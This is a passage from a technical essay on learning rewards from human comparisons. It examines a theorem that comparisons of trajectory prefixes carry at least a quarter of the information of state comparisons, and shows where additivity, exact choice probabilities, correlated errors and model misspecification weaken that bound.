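(1/K) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ − x̄x̄ᵀ = (1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ,

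where x̄ is the plain average of the options' features. The right-hand side contains only differences between pairs of options. With two options it is zzᵀ/4, where z is their feature difference.

Under these premises, the theorem states that

I_prefix ≥ ¼ I_state

in the Loewner order, where each side adds up the information from all H steps and all sets of trajectories. The order makes this a claim about every direction at once. If the state comparisons determine all the weights, the Cramér-Rao limit on the variance of any weight, or any combination of weights, is at most four times as large with prefixes. The limit on the standard error is at most twice as large.

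### A short proof

Take two of the trajectories. Let z_h be the difference between their state features at step h and w_h the difference between their prefix features. Additivity gives w_h = z₁ + … + z_h, so

z_h = w_h − w_{h−1}, with w₀ = 0.

Now pick any direction v and write a_h for the number v·w_h. For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², so

(v·z_h)² = (a_h − a_{h−1})² ≤ 2a_h² + 2a_{h−1}².

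When we add up the H steps, each a_h² appears at most twice on the right, once for the current prefix and once for the previous one. Each appearance has a factor of 2, which gives

Σ (v·z_h)² ≤ 4 Σ a_h².

The left side times 1/K² is the state information in direction v, and the sum on the right times 1/K² is the prefix information. Adding the inequality over all pairs of options and all sets of trajectories proves the theorem.

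The argument also shows how much room is left. The right side exceeds the left by exactly

Σ (a_h + a_{h−1})² + 2a_H²,

which is zero only if every a_h is zero. So whenever there is any information to compare, prefixes carry strictly more than a quarter of it.

### The proof by eigenvalues

Schacht and colleagues take a longer route, which gives the exact constant for each horizon. They write the running sum as a matrix S with ones on and below the diagonal. For three steps,

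S = [1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0; 1, 1, 1] and SᵀS = [3, 2, 1; 2, 2, 1; 1, 1, 1].

Stack the step differences in direction v into a column z. The column of prefix differences is Sz, and its sum of squares is zᵀSᵀSz. The ratio of prefix to state information for this pattern is therefore zᵀSᵀSz divided by zᵀz, which always lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of SᵀS. The eigenvalues are

λ_k = 1 / (4 sin²((2k − 1)π / (2(2H + 1)))), for k = 1, …, H.

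A squared sine is at most 1, so every eigenvalue is at least 1/4. To extend the result from one pair to K options, Schacht and colleagues combine SᵀS with a matrix that subtracts the average option. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the inequality still holds.

They quote the formula for the eigenvalues as a known result, but it takes only a few lines to derive. SSᵀ has the same eigenvalues as SᵀS, and its inverse turns a column a into second differences: entry h is 2a_h − a_{h−1} − a_{h+1}, with a₀ = 0. Try a_h = sin(hα). Then

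2 sin(hα) − sin((h − 1)α) − sin((h + 1)α) = 2(1 − cos α) sin(hα),

so the sine wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2(1 − cos α), or 4 sin²(α/2), provided that it also fits the last row. That row is a_H − a_{H−1}, which matches the pattern only if a_{H+1} = a_H. This requires α to be an odd multiple of π/(2H + 1), and inverting 4 sin²(α/2) gives the formula.

The same matrix appears in *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026), a statistics paper unrelated to preferences. It contains a full derivation and notes that SSᵀ, whose (i, j) entry is min(i, j), is the covariance matrix of a random walk. The random-walk interpretation gives the typical ratio as well as the extremes. If the step differences are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the prefix difference is a random walk, and its expected square grows in proportion to h. The ratio of the expected information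 is then (1 + 2 + … + H)/H = (H + 1)/2, which is also the average of the eigenvalues.

| Steps | Smallest ratio | Ratio for independent steps | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 2 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 5.5 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 0.2502 | 25.5 | 1,034 |

For three steps, the middle eigenvalue is 0.64. The smallest ratio quickly approaches one quarter and then barely changes, while the others keep growing. Under its assumptions, the theorem's bound is therefore very conservative for prefix feedback.

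### Differences that cancel

A single feature and three steps are enough to show which trajectories lie at each end.

| Step differences | Prefix differences | Sum of squares, prefixes / states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 14 / 3 | 4.67 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| 1, −2.25, 1.80 | 1, −1.25, 0.55 | 2.87 / 9.30 | 0.31 |

In the bottom row, each step more than undoes one trajectory's lead. A user who compares prefixes sees only what is left after each reversal, and so misses the large differences that comparing states would show at every step. If the prefix difference kept flipping between +1 and −1, every step difference after the first would be 2 or −2. Each of those step differences would be twice the size of the matching prefix difference, so its square would be four times as large, which is where the one-quarter in the bound comes from. A finite trajectory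 can't quite reach the bound because the first step has no earlier lead to reverse.

Discrete versions of Wirtinger's inequality, which compares the size of a function with the size of its slope, give the same floor. Gao (2007), in *A note on l² norms of weighted mean matrices*, attributes the following one to Milovanović and Milovanović (1982), in *On Discrete inequalities of Wirtinger's Type*:

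a₁² + Σ (a_h − a_{h+1})² + a_H² ≤ 2(1 + cos(π/(H + 1))) Σ a_h²,

where the sum on the left runs from 1 to H − 1. The left side is the state information in one direction plus an extra a_H², and the constant on the right is always below 4. For six steps it guarantees a ratio of 0.263, just under the exact 0.265. The small loss comes from the extra term, which amounts to forcing the prefix difference back to zero after the last step.

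### Differences that accumulate

The top row of the table shows the opposite case, where one trajectory is a little better at every step, so its lead grows as the prefix gets longer. If the difference is 1 at each of H steps, the squared prefix differences sum to 1 + 4 + … + H², or roughly H³/3, while the squared step differences sum to only H.

No pattern can do much better than that. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a_h² is at most h times the sum of the squared step differences up to step h. Adding over all prefixes bounds the ratio by 1 + 2 + … + H = H(H + 1)/2, which is 21 for six steps. The sharp bound is the largest eigenvalue, and it follows from an inequality that Fan, Taussky and Todd published in 1955. As Moslehian (2011), in *Ky Fan inequalities*, gives it, any numbers with a₀ = 0 satisfy

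2(1 − cos(π/(2H + 1))) Σ a_h² ≤ Σ (a_h − a_{h−1})².

Dividing by the constant on the left turns this into an upper bound on prefix information:

I_prefix ≤ I_state / (2(1 − cos(π/(2H + 1)))).

For small x, 2(1 − cos x) is close to x², so the factor is about (2H + 1)²/π² and grows like 4H²/π².

Moslehian also notes that the two sides are equal when a_h is proportional to sin(hπ/(2H + 1)). This is a quarter of a sine wave, which rises steeply at first and levels off towards the end. For three steps, the step differences are in the proportion 1, 0.80, 0.45. Early differences are larger because a difference counts in every prefix from its step onward, so one at the last step counts only once.

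Real trajectories usually mix the two patterns. The two prompts compared earlier differ only at step two, where golden haze and grey drizzle have a feature difference of (0.6, −0.4), and at step five, where moonlight and low sun differ by (−0.8, 0). The prefix difference is (0.6, −0.4) at steps two to four and (−0.2, −0.4) at steps five and six. Under the uniform-choice approximation,

I_state = ¼ [1.00, −0.24; −0.24, 0.16] and I_prefix = ¼ [1.16, −0.56; −0.56, 0.80].

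The entry for warmth hardly changes, but the entry for clutter is five times as large. The difference in clutter appears in only one state comparison, at step two, but it stays in all the later prefixes. After step five, it no longer comes with a large difference in warmth. Prefixes carry at least as much information as states in every direction here, and exactly as much in the direction (2, 1).

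### Exact choice probabilities

The uniform-choice approximation assumes that all options are equally likely to be chosen. This is reasonable when score gaps are small, but gaps between prefixes are often larger than gaps between the states they contain, so prefix comparisons lose more information to saturation. The table shows the ratio recalculated for a single feature and two options using the true probabilities, with each squared difference multiplied by its own p(1 − p).

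| Step differences | Approximation | θ = 1 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15.2 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, −2.25, 1.80 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9.8 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |

With six equal differences and θ = 4, the ratio of prefix information to state information is 0.18, which is below the theorem's floor. The gaps between the prefixes are 4, 8, 12 and so on, so nearly all the prefix information comes from the first comparison, where the prefix is the same as the state. As θ grows further, the ratio falls towards 1/6. For H steps it falls towards 1/H, so no constant floor can hold for all horizons.

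The bottom row is worse because one trajectory starts with such a large advantage that the user picks it almost every time after that. We therefore learn almost nothing from the later prefixes about the five smaller differences. In the prompt system, a single ambience phrase that a user loves could have this effect on every later question. State comparisons avoid this problem because earlier differences don't carry over into later comparisons.

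Predictable answers can also favour prefixes. The pattern that does worst under the approximation has a ratio of 2.7 at θ = 4, because its reversals make the step gaps larger than most of the prefix gaps. The same happens with the two prompts, whose prefix gap returns to zero at step five. With a hundred prefix comparisons at each step, the lower limits on the standard errors are 0.26 for warmth and 0.28 for clutter, compared with 0.33 and 0.84 for state comparisons.

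Schacht and colleagues justify the approximation as an average over a prior belief about θ. For two options, the choice probability p averages exactly 1/2 under any prior that treats θ and −θ as equally likely. But the information depends on p(1 − p), whose average is 1/4 minus the variance of p. The approximation leaves out this variance, which grows with the gap, so it overstates the information more for prefixes whose differences accumulate. If θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averaging the information itself gives a ratio of about 6.0 for six equal differences, rather than 15.2.

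A weaker theorem survives with exact probabilities. For two options, p(1 − p) is never above 1/4, so the state information is at most a quarter of Σ z_h z_hᵀ, which by the short proof is at most Σ w_h w_hᵀ. If no prefix gap is larger than G, and κ is the value of p(1 − p) at a gap of G, the prefix information is at least κ Σ w_h w_hᵀ. Therefore

I_prefix ≥ κ I_state.

When all the gaps are zero, κ is 1/4 and we recover the original constant. For larger gaps, this lower bound is often far below the true ratio. With six equal differences and θ = 1, the bound is 0.0025, while the true ratio is 1.3. A sharper constant would have to use each question's weight separately. Milovanović and Milovanović describe a general method for finding the best constants when every term has its own weight in *Discrete Inequalities of Wirtinger's Type*, but here the weights depend on the unknown θ.

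### Errors that recur from one prefix to the next

Even with the right probabilities, the theorem adds up the information from H answers as if they were independent, and the estimation procedure of Schacht and colleagues also assumes independence. This assumption is doubtful for nested prefixes, because a user who likes one image for a reason that the features don't capture may also favour its later versions.

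The clearest case is a pair of trajectories that differ only at the first step. All six prefix comparisons then have the same feature difference, and under the theory they carry six times the information of the single useful state comparison. If the user's error is the same every time, all six answers are the same and together carry only as much information as one.

Cases in between are easier to analyze if we assume that the user reports the size of the score gap as a number, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. If the errors in any two reports have correlation ρ, the six reports in this example carry as much information as 6/(1 + 5ρ) independent ones, or 1.7 when ρ = 0.5. A learner that assumed independence would then understate its standard error by a factor of 1.9.

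Recurring errors may reduce the gains from accumulation, but they mainly leave the lower bound intact. When the prefix difference keeps changing sign, an error shared by all the reports doesn't change sign with it, so the learner can largely separate the two. For prefix differences of 1, −2.25 and 1.80, an error correlation of 0.5 raises the ratio from 0.31 to 0.61 if the learner accounts for the correlation.

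The patterns do not matter if each new step adds its own independent error to the user's impression and that error persists in every later prefix. Subtracting neighbouring reports then recovers exactly what the user would have reported about each state, with independent errors of the original size. The ratio is therefore 1 for every set of trajectories, and the order of the questions makes no difference. This seems a fairly natural model of how someone might judge a growing prompt.

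A researcher who suspects recurring errors could ask about only one prefix from each set of trajectories and vary the step from set to set. Getting the same number of answers would then require more trajectories, which are easy to collect from a prompt system but hard to collect from a physical robot.

### Equal numbers of questions

The theorem compares H questions about prefixes with H questions about states, but the two sets can take different amounts of a person's time. If each step takes equally long to watch, as in a video of a robot, the prefixes contain H(H + 1)/2 steps per trajectory and the states only H. Prefixes then take (H + 1)/2 times as long to watch, which is exactly the factor by which they gain information when the step differences are independent, so on average their advantage per minute of viewing disappears. The advantage remains for images, because a picture made from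 half a prompt takes about as long to look at as one made from the whole prompt.

The comparison also assumes that both kinds of question have equally noisy answers. If a user answers one kind less consistently, so that its rationality coefficient β is half as large, its information falls to a quarter. States are awkward to judge on their own, so β could easily be that much smaller for them. Prefixes would then carry at least as much information as states in every direction, under the uniform-choice approximation. If long prefixes were harder to judge instead, and β were halved for them, the lower bound would drop from one quarter to one sixteenth. The experiments of Schacht and colleagues all use prefix answers, so they don't help decide between these possibilities.

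### Trajectories chosen for state comparisons

Schacht and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a policy they optimise for state comparisons also improves the prefix comparisons. This does not follow, because the theorem guarantees only a minimum amount of prefix information, and raising that minimum need not raise the actual amount. For example, replacing step differences of 1, 1, 1 with 1, −2.25, 1.80 raises the state information from 3 to 9.3 but cuts the prefix information from 14 to 2.9, both in units of one quarter.

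The upper bound shows how far the chosen trajectories can fall short of the best ones. Suppose a criterion doubles when the information doubles, and one design maximises it for states while another maximises it for prefixes. For six steps, the state design has at least 0.265 times as much prefix information as state information. It also has at least as much state information as the prefix design, as measured by the criterion. The prefix design has at most 17.2 times as much prefix information as state information. The state design is therefore guaranteed only 0.265/17.2, or 1.5%, of the best achievable value for prefixes. For three steps, the guarantee is 6%.

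The weakness of the guarantee reflects something that the state-based formula leaves out. It depends only on how often each policy visits each state at each step, not on which states occur together in one trajectory. Imagine a prompt system with six steps in which every phrase is either warm (+1) or cold (−1), and consider three ways of writing prompts:

| Rule for choosing phrases | State information | Prefix information | Ratio |
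|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and keep the result | 6 | 91 | 15.2 |
| Toss a new coin at every step | 6 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Toss a coin once, then alternate | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

The numbers are expected values under the uniform-choice approximation, in units of half a squared feature step, for two prompts written independently by the same rule. Every phrase is warm half the time under all three rules, so a method based only on state comparisons would rate the rules equally. For prefix comparisons, the best rule provides thirty times as much information as the worst. With exact probabilities and strong tastes, the order could change again, because prompts that stay warm or cold throughout soon become too easy to tell apart.

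## When additive features fail

The one-quarter bound applies only when the features of a prefix are the sum of the features of its steps. With a linear reward, this assumption also implies that a part shared by both options does not affect the choice between them. If a user picks golden haze over grey drizzle 83% of the time, that rate must stay the same when both prompts also contain watercolour, moonlight or anything else.

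### What additivity asks of a person

Economists studied this kind of condition long before anyone learned rewards from comparisons. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience, the preference for having good things sooner, from simple postulates about how a person values consumption over an endless future. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, present the intuitive part of his theory as two axioms. Under the first, if two plans are identical from the third period on, replacing that shared future with another in both plans must not change which one the person prefers. Under the second, stationarity, if two plans have the same first period, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier must not change the preference.

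Together with some technical conditions, the axioms hold exactly when the person ranks plans by

Σ γ^(t−1) u(xₜ),

where u(xₜ) is the value of what they consume in period t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The first axiom mentions only the first two periods, but stationarity carries it over to the later ones. Koopmans had imposed his axioms on every conceivable plan, and this had the unforeseen effect of forcing u to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the axioms to plans whose remote future hardly affects the preference.

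Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) ask the same question about trajectories in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a person with consistent preferences between lotteries acts as if maximising expected utility. The theorem gives each trajectory its own utility but doesn't specify how the utilities of overlapping trajectories are related. Bobu and colleagues are therefore right to call a sum over steps consistent with classical utility theory, but the theory doesn't require a sum.

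The missing premise has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker one, memorylessness, says that a shared beginning must not change which continuation the person prefers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memoryless preferences have a utility of the form

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ),

where t is one transition, τ is whatever comes after it, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The utility of a three-step trajectory is therefore r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. The ordinary sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom, which they call additivity and which sets every multiplier to 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the same difference in terms of discounting: memorylessness allows each transition its own discount factor, and additivity requires all of them to be 1.

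Memoryless preferences can still violate additivity when two options share an ending. Suppose opening A has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1, and opening B has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2. Without an ending, A is better by 1. With a shared ending worth 3, A scores 4 and B scores 6, so the person prefers B. A shared beginning can change how often the person chooses the preferred option, but it can't reverse the preference. If the beginning has a multiplier of ½, a gap of 1.6 shrinks to 0.8, and the probability of choosing the preferred option falls from 83% to 69%.

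These results also assume continuity, which means that if a person ranks three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good to them as the middle one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops this axiom and obtains a list of rewards in order of priority, with a matrix in place of each multiplier. Such a list can represent a person who would not accept any risk of a collision, however small, for any gain in speed, but a linear reward with finite weights cannot.

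Real preferences over time often violate the economists' axioms. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, and violations of it led to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting. Kochov notes that a growing number of findings are hard to reconcile with utility that is additively separable over time. This evidence comes from research on consumption, so we can't infer from it how often people violate additivity when they compare robot clips or images.

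### A preference that no weights can fit

Suppose golden haze and moonlight each improve a plain prompt by 1, but they clash, and a prompt with both is worth −1. If the plain prompt is worth 0, the two phrases need weights of 1 each, and their sum is 2. No other weights work either. Additivity requires

value(both) − value(haze) − value(moonlight) + value(plain) = 0,

and here the left side is −1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −3.

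All four prompts are needed to detect the failure. If a researcher never shows the plain prompt, a weight of −2 for each phrase fits every answer perfectly. Each phrase alone scores −2 and the combination scores −4, which gives the correct gaps of 0 between the two single phrases and 2 between either one and the combination. But a learner with these weights will wrongly predict that adding either phrase to a plain prompt makes it worse.

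### Known mixtures of step features

Some departures from a simple sum do little harm, such as when the person weights the steps unequally but the learner knows the weights. Let the rows of a matrix Φ be the features of the H steps, and let the rows of LΦ be the features of the prefixes, where L is a known invertible matrix. The simple sum is the case where L has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it.

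For a pair of trajectories and a direction v, let z be the column of step differences in that direction. The prefix differences are then Lz. The smallest singular value of L, written σ_min, is the smallest factor by which L can stretch a column, so

‖Lz‖² ≥ σ_min² ‖z‖².

Adding this up over all pairs gives I_prefix ≥ σ_min² I_state under the uniform-choice approximation. No larger constant works for every set of trajectories.

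If a person's impression fades, each new step multiplies the weight of every earlier step by b, a number between 0 and 1. The prefix features then follow ψ_h = φ(s_h) + bψ_{h−1}, so a step difference is a prefix difference minus b times the previous prefix difference. By the triangle inequality, the column of step differences is at most 1 + b times as long as the column of prefix differences, so the prefixes keep at least 1/(1 + b)² of the information. This bound is the familiar quarter when b = 1. When b = 0, only the latest step counts, and prefix comparisons become state comparisons.

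Averaging is worse. If a person judges a prefix by the average of its steps, a difference only at the last step appears in a single comparison, divided by H. Its square is 1/H² of what a state comparison would show, so the floor is at most 1/H² of that value. Discounting has a similar effect, because a difference at the last step has weight γ^(H−1), which limits the floor to γ^(2(H−1)).

| How the steps count | General limit on the floor | Limit for six steps | Exact floor for six steps |
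|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | at least 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.265 |
| Fading impression, b = 0.5 | at least 1/(1 + b)² | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | at most γ^(2(H−1)) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Average over the prefix | at most 1/H² | 0.028 | 0.013 |

The exact floors for discounting and averaging are well below their limits because some patterns of differences are even harder to detect than a difference at the last step. The low floor for discounting is less worrying than it looks. Prefixes reveal little about late steps because the person gives those steps little weight, and an agent that maximises the same discounted return doesn't need to know as much about them.

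All of this assumes that the learner knows L. If a person's impression fades with b = 0.5 but the learner assumes a simple sum, its reward estimates will be biased. Suppose one clip has rewards of 2 and then 0, and another has 0 and then 1.5. The sums are 2 and 1.5, but the person's scores are 1 and 1.5, so the person usually chooses the clip with the lower return.

Without some such structure, the information that comparisons give about θ has no positive lower bound. If the only feature is whether the picture shows a gate, all prompts that start from "a photo of a gate" have the same feature value at every step. Comparisons between them then give no information about θ, even if users strongly prefer some of them to others.

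### Embeddings scaled to length one

The features in Schacht and colleagues' prompt system fall between these extremes. The system represents each phrase and each unfinished prompt by a CLIP vector scaled to length one. The sum of two such vectors has length one only if the angle between them is 120 degrees. Phrases such as "golden haze" and "low sun" are related, so there is no reason to expect their vectors to be that far apart.

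Even if CLIP added the phrase vectors and rescaled the sum, most of the one-quarter guarantee would disappear. Suppose the cosine between any two phrases is 0.6. The sum of h phrase vectors then has a squared length of h + 0.6h(h − 1), which is 24 for six phrases. After rescaling, two finished prompts that differ only in their last phrase have a squared feature difference 1/24 that of the two phrases alone. Rescaling therefore acts much like averaging, since each new phrase moves the prompt's vector less than the one before.

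Rescaling also has the advantage of limiting score differences. If the user's weights have length one, as the simulated users' did, the scores of two prompts can differ by at most 2. The user then picks the better prompt at most 88% of the time, so choice probabilities can't saturate on long prefixes the way they do with growing sums.

The estimate of θ doesn't depend on additivity, because Schacht and colleagues fit it to the embeddings of the unfinished prompts themselves. A user whose scores are linear in those embeddings still fits the model exactly. However, their formula for choosing informative prompts uses the embeddings of single phrases, and the theorem meant to connect it to answers about unfinished prompts no longer applies. A phrase also has no fixed reward, because its effect on the score depends on the rest of the prompt. To find the user's favourite prompt, the system must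 therefore score whole prompts instead of picking the best phrase from each list.

### Text that changes its meaning

Language is harder because later words can reverse the meaning of earlier ones. "The restaurant was wonderful until we tasted the food" starts as praise and ends as a complaint. After "We expected the worst", the words "until we tasted the food" have the opposite effect. A fixed reward for these words must therefore be wrong in at least one of the sentences.

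There is a way to save additivity in principle. Schacht and colleagues point out that the state of a language model can be the whole text written so far. If V is the value of a text to the reader, we can define the reward of a new word as

r = V(text with the word) − V(text without it).

These rewards always add up to the value of the finished text minus the value of the empty text. This holds for any value function V, so summing rewards over such states does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. The restriction comes from the features. A learner will almost never see the same long text twice, so it has to assume that some texts resemble others, and using additive word features is one way to do that.

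A related problem arises when developers train a reward model on complete answers and then use it to steer a language model word by word. The training loss depends only on the scores of complete answers, so two reward models that agree on all of those scores have the same loss, even if their scores for unfinished answers differ arbitrarily. The score a reward model gives an unfinished answer therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise.

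It's also unclear what the score of an unfinished answer should mean. Suppose opening X leads to an answer worth 3 or −3 with equal probability, and opening Y always leads to an answer worth 1.

| Meaning of the prefix score | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|
| Average reward of the complete answers | −1 |
| Score learned from prefixes labelled with the choice between their complete answers | −0.20 |
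| Score for sampling complete answers in proportion to the exponential of their reward | 1.31 |

The middle row shows the common-sense remedy of training on prefixes and giving each pair the label of the complete answers. A reader prefers X to Y with probability 88% when X ends well and 1.8% when X ends badly. The average is 45%, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.20.

For the last row, suppose the language model should produce each complete answer with its original probability times the exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an opening is then multiplied by the average of exp(reward) over its endings, before rescaling. The right score for an opening is the logarithm of that average, which is 2.31 for X and 1 for Y. If the two openings were equally likely at first, the steered model should choose X 3.7 times as often as Y. Using average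 rewards instead would make it choose X only 0.37 times as often as Y. The average reward is too low a score for X because the model can still steer away from the bad ending. None of the three scores is a sum of fixed word rewards, and a developer has to decide which one suits the application before collecting labels.

### Rewards that depend on what happened before

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an example of a preference that isn't memoryless. An agent passes through one of two states, reaches a common third state, and then chooses between two endings. The person prefers one ending after the first route and the other ending after the second. Similarly, a user of the prompt system might want golden haze with moonlight but grey drizzle with low sun. The agent can't choose the right ending unless it remembers which route it took, whereas with memoryless preferences an optimal policy needs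 only the current state.

The usual remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. If opening a door is worth something only after the robot has picked up a key, the state can include a flag for whether it has the key. The features of a prefix are then sums again, and the one-quarter bound holds for comparisons of the enlarged states. But somebody has to know which flags matter, and each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags turn the 25 cells of a small grid into 25,600 states.

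For a memoryless person, adding one number to the state, the product of all multipliers so far, is enough to handle the multipliers. The score is then a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the running product at that step. However, the learner doesn't know the multipliers, and they can differ between two trajectories in the same comparison. The prefix features are then no longer the same known mixture for all trajectories, so the floor based on σ_min doesn't apply.

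Zolnouri and Cayci describe work by Kausik and colleagues in which feedback depends on the person's hidden internal state as well as the observable state of the environment. For example, a user who has just seen three gloomy pictures may be more likely than usual to pick a sunny one. Adding flags for the robot's past would not capture this, because the relevant history includes the earlier questions.

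### Judging by peaks and endings

Preferences over long clips can fail to be additive because people judge the clips from memory. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people remember an episode by its most intense moment and its last moment, and its length matters little. A simple version of the rule scores a clip by averaging the scores of those two moments.

Suppose one clip has two steps with rewards of −8 each, and another has the same two steps followed by one with a reward of −4. The returns are −16 and −20, so the shorter clip is better. Under the peak-end rule, the shorter clip scores (−8 − 8)/2 = −8 and the longer one (−8 − 4)/2 = −6. A person who follows the rule with softmax noise chooses the longer clip 88% of the time. A learner that assumes the person sums rewards infers a reward of 2 for the extra step instead of −4, and an agent trained on this reward would seek out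 mildly bad endings.

The rule causes less trouble when the prefixes being compared are equally long. Once the worst moments of both trajectories have passed, the gap between two prefixes is half the gap between those moments plus half the gap between the latest steps. The first term is the same in every later question, so changes in the answers reflect only the latest steps. The learner could estimate this term for each pair of trajectories, which would add one unknown per pair.

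How much the rule matters depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted one to two seconds, so people had little to remember. In the prompt system, the user sees the whole prefix at once as a picture and has nothing to remember. Someone comparing two ten-minute recordings of a household robot has to rely on memory, so a sum of step rewards is much harder to defend in that case.

### States that the learner has to infer

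In the cases above, the learner knows which states the trajectories visited. In Zolnouri and Cayci's setting, it has to infer them from noisy observations. For example, a closed box might be full in one trajectory and empty in another. The box looks the same in both, but the earlier observations make one case more likely than the other. A reward model that uses only the current observation assigns both the same reward, however much data it is trained on.

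Their learner therefore computes a belief, a probability for each hidden state given everything it has observed. A step's features are the average of the state features under this belief, and a trajectory's features are the sum over its steps. The features are still additive, but they may be wrong because the learner computes its beliefs with an estimated model of the environment.

A wrong model introduces a new error into the belief at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the errors don't pile up indefinitely if the environment forgets its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two hidden states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between their observation probabilities. Both overlaps lie between 0 and 1. The condition is

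α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

and the expected belief error is then at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that a single step can add. With overlaps of 0.7 and 0.5, α is 0.75 and the factor is 4. If every action has one certain result and two states lead to different places, κ_P is 0 and the condition fails. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

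The belief error then enters the bound on the estimated reward weights. Let T be the number of steps, B the greatest length of a step's feature vector, W the greatest length of the weight vector, and ε a bound on the average belief error along each trajectory. The part of the bound that comes from wrong beliefs is

(8TBε / (ρ√ζ)) · (1 + TBW/2),

where ρ = 1/(2 + exp(2TBW) + exp(−2TBW)) is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), and ζ is a regularisation constant. A further term, 2W√ζ, comes from the regularisation. Making ζ larger shrinks the first term and increases the second. Zolnouri and Cayci set it roughly in proportion to ε, so both terms shrink like √ε. Halving this part of the bound therefore requires beliefs that are four times as accurate.

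The bound is too loose to show how accurate the beliefs have to be. With six steps, B = W = 1, ε = 0.01 and the free constant in ζ set to 2, the belief term is about 90,000. The limits on the features and weights alone already keep the error, measured in the same way, to at most about 25. The bound is still useful for showing which errors remain as the number of comparisons grows.

Their choice model also assumes that people judge by the expected reward under correct beliefs, but a person who can see inside the box judges its actual contents. Suppose the box is equally likely to be full, and worth 3, or empty, and worth −3. Its expected reward is 0, so the model predicts that people choose it 27% of the time over an alternative worth 1. People who know the contents would choose it 45% of the time, by the same calculation as for the two openings above. Perfect beliefs would not remove this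 error, because the softmax of an average isn't the average of the softmax.

### What a wrong model converges to

When no weights fit a person's choices, maximum likelihood still returns an estimate, and it still settles down as answers accumulate. For two-option questions, the limit θ₀ solves

E[z(p − σ(z·θ₀))] = 0,

where z is the feature difference, p is the true probability that the person picks the first option, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the probability that the model predicts for a gap of u, and E averages over the questions. Under θ₀, the average features of the options that the model expects people to choose match those of the options they do choose. Among all weights, θ₀ makes the answers most probable on average. It can still be wrong about every single question.

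θ₀ also depends on which questions the researcher asks. The table returns to the clash between golden haze and moonlight, where one phrase is worth 1 and both together are worth −1. The learner gets unlimited answers and gives each phrase a weight.

| Questions | Weight of each phrase | Prompt the learner would choose | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt against one phrase | 1 | both phrases | −1 |
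| One phrase against both | −2 | plain prompt | 0 |
| All six pairs equally often | −0.39 | plain prompt | 0 |

The best prompt has one phrase and is worth 1, and none of the three learners finds it. When the model is wrong, the value the estimate converges to depends on the questions, so a method that selects informative questions also affects the error that remains. With a correct model, the choice of questions would affect how accurate the estimate is but not the value it converges to.

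The spread of the estimate around θ₀ needs a new formula too. Let g be the gradient of the log-likelihood for one answer at θ₀, and let ḡ be its average over n answers. With enough data, the usual expansion gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹ḡ, where H is the average curvature, E[σ(z·θ₀)(1 − σ(z·θ₀))zzᵀ]. If J is the covariance of g, the covariance of the estimate is approximately

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because J stands between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n, the inverse of the Fisher information. Schacht and colleagues use this equality to prove their error bound, so the bound depends on the assumption that some θ correctly describes the user's choices.

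With 600 answers spread evenly at random over the six pairs in the last row, the sandwich formula gives each phrase's weight a standard error of 0.102 and a 95% interval from −0.59 to −0.19. With 60,000 answers, the interval is −0.41 to −0.37. The effect of adding one phrase to a plain prompt is still 1, so the extra data only narrow the interval around a weight with the wrong sign. With 600 answers, the ordinary formula gives almost the same standard error, 0.103, so agreement between the two formulas is not evidence that the model is correct.

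The formulas differ more when a user's errors recur from one nested prefix to the next. In that case, J should be calculated by adding up the gradients for all the answers about each set of trajectories, then taking the covariance across sets. This corrects the standard error but requires many independent sets of trajectories, and it does not change θ₀.

### Better features and what they cost

The most direct fix for two clashing phrases is to add a feature that equals 1 when both are present. With a weight of −3 on this feature, the model fits all four prompts exactly. But if about 5,000 phrases are spread equally over six lists, covering every pair from different lists would take about 10 million such features. Products of CLIP features need fewer weights, but 768 features still have 295,296 squares and pairwise products, far more than a few hundred answers can determine.

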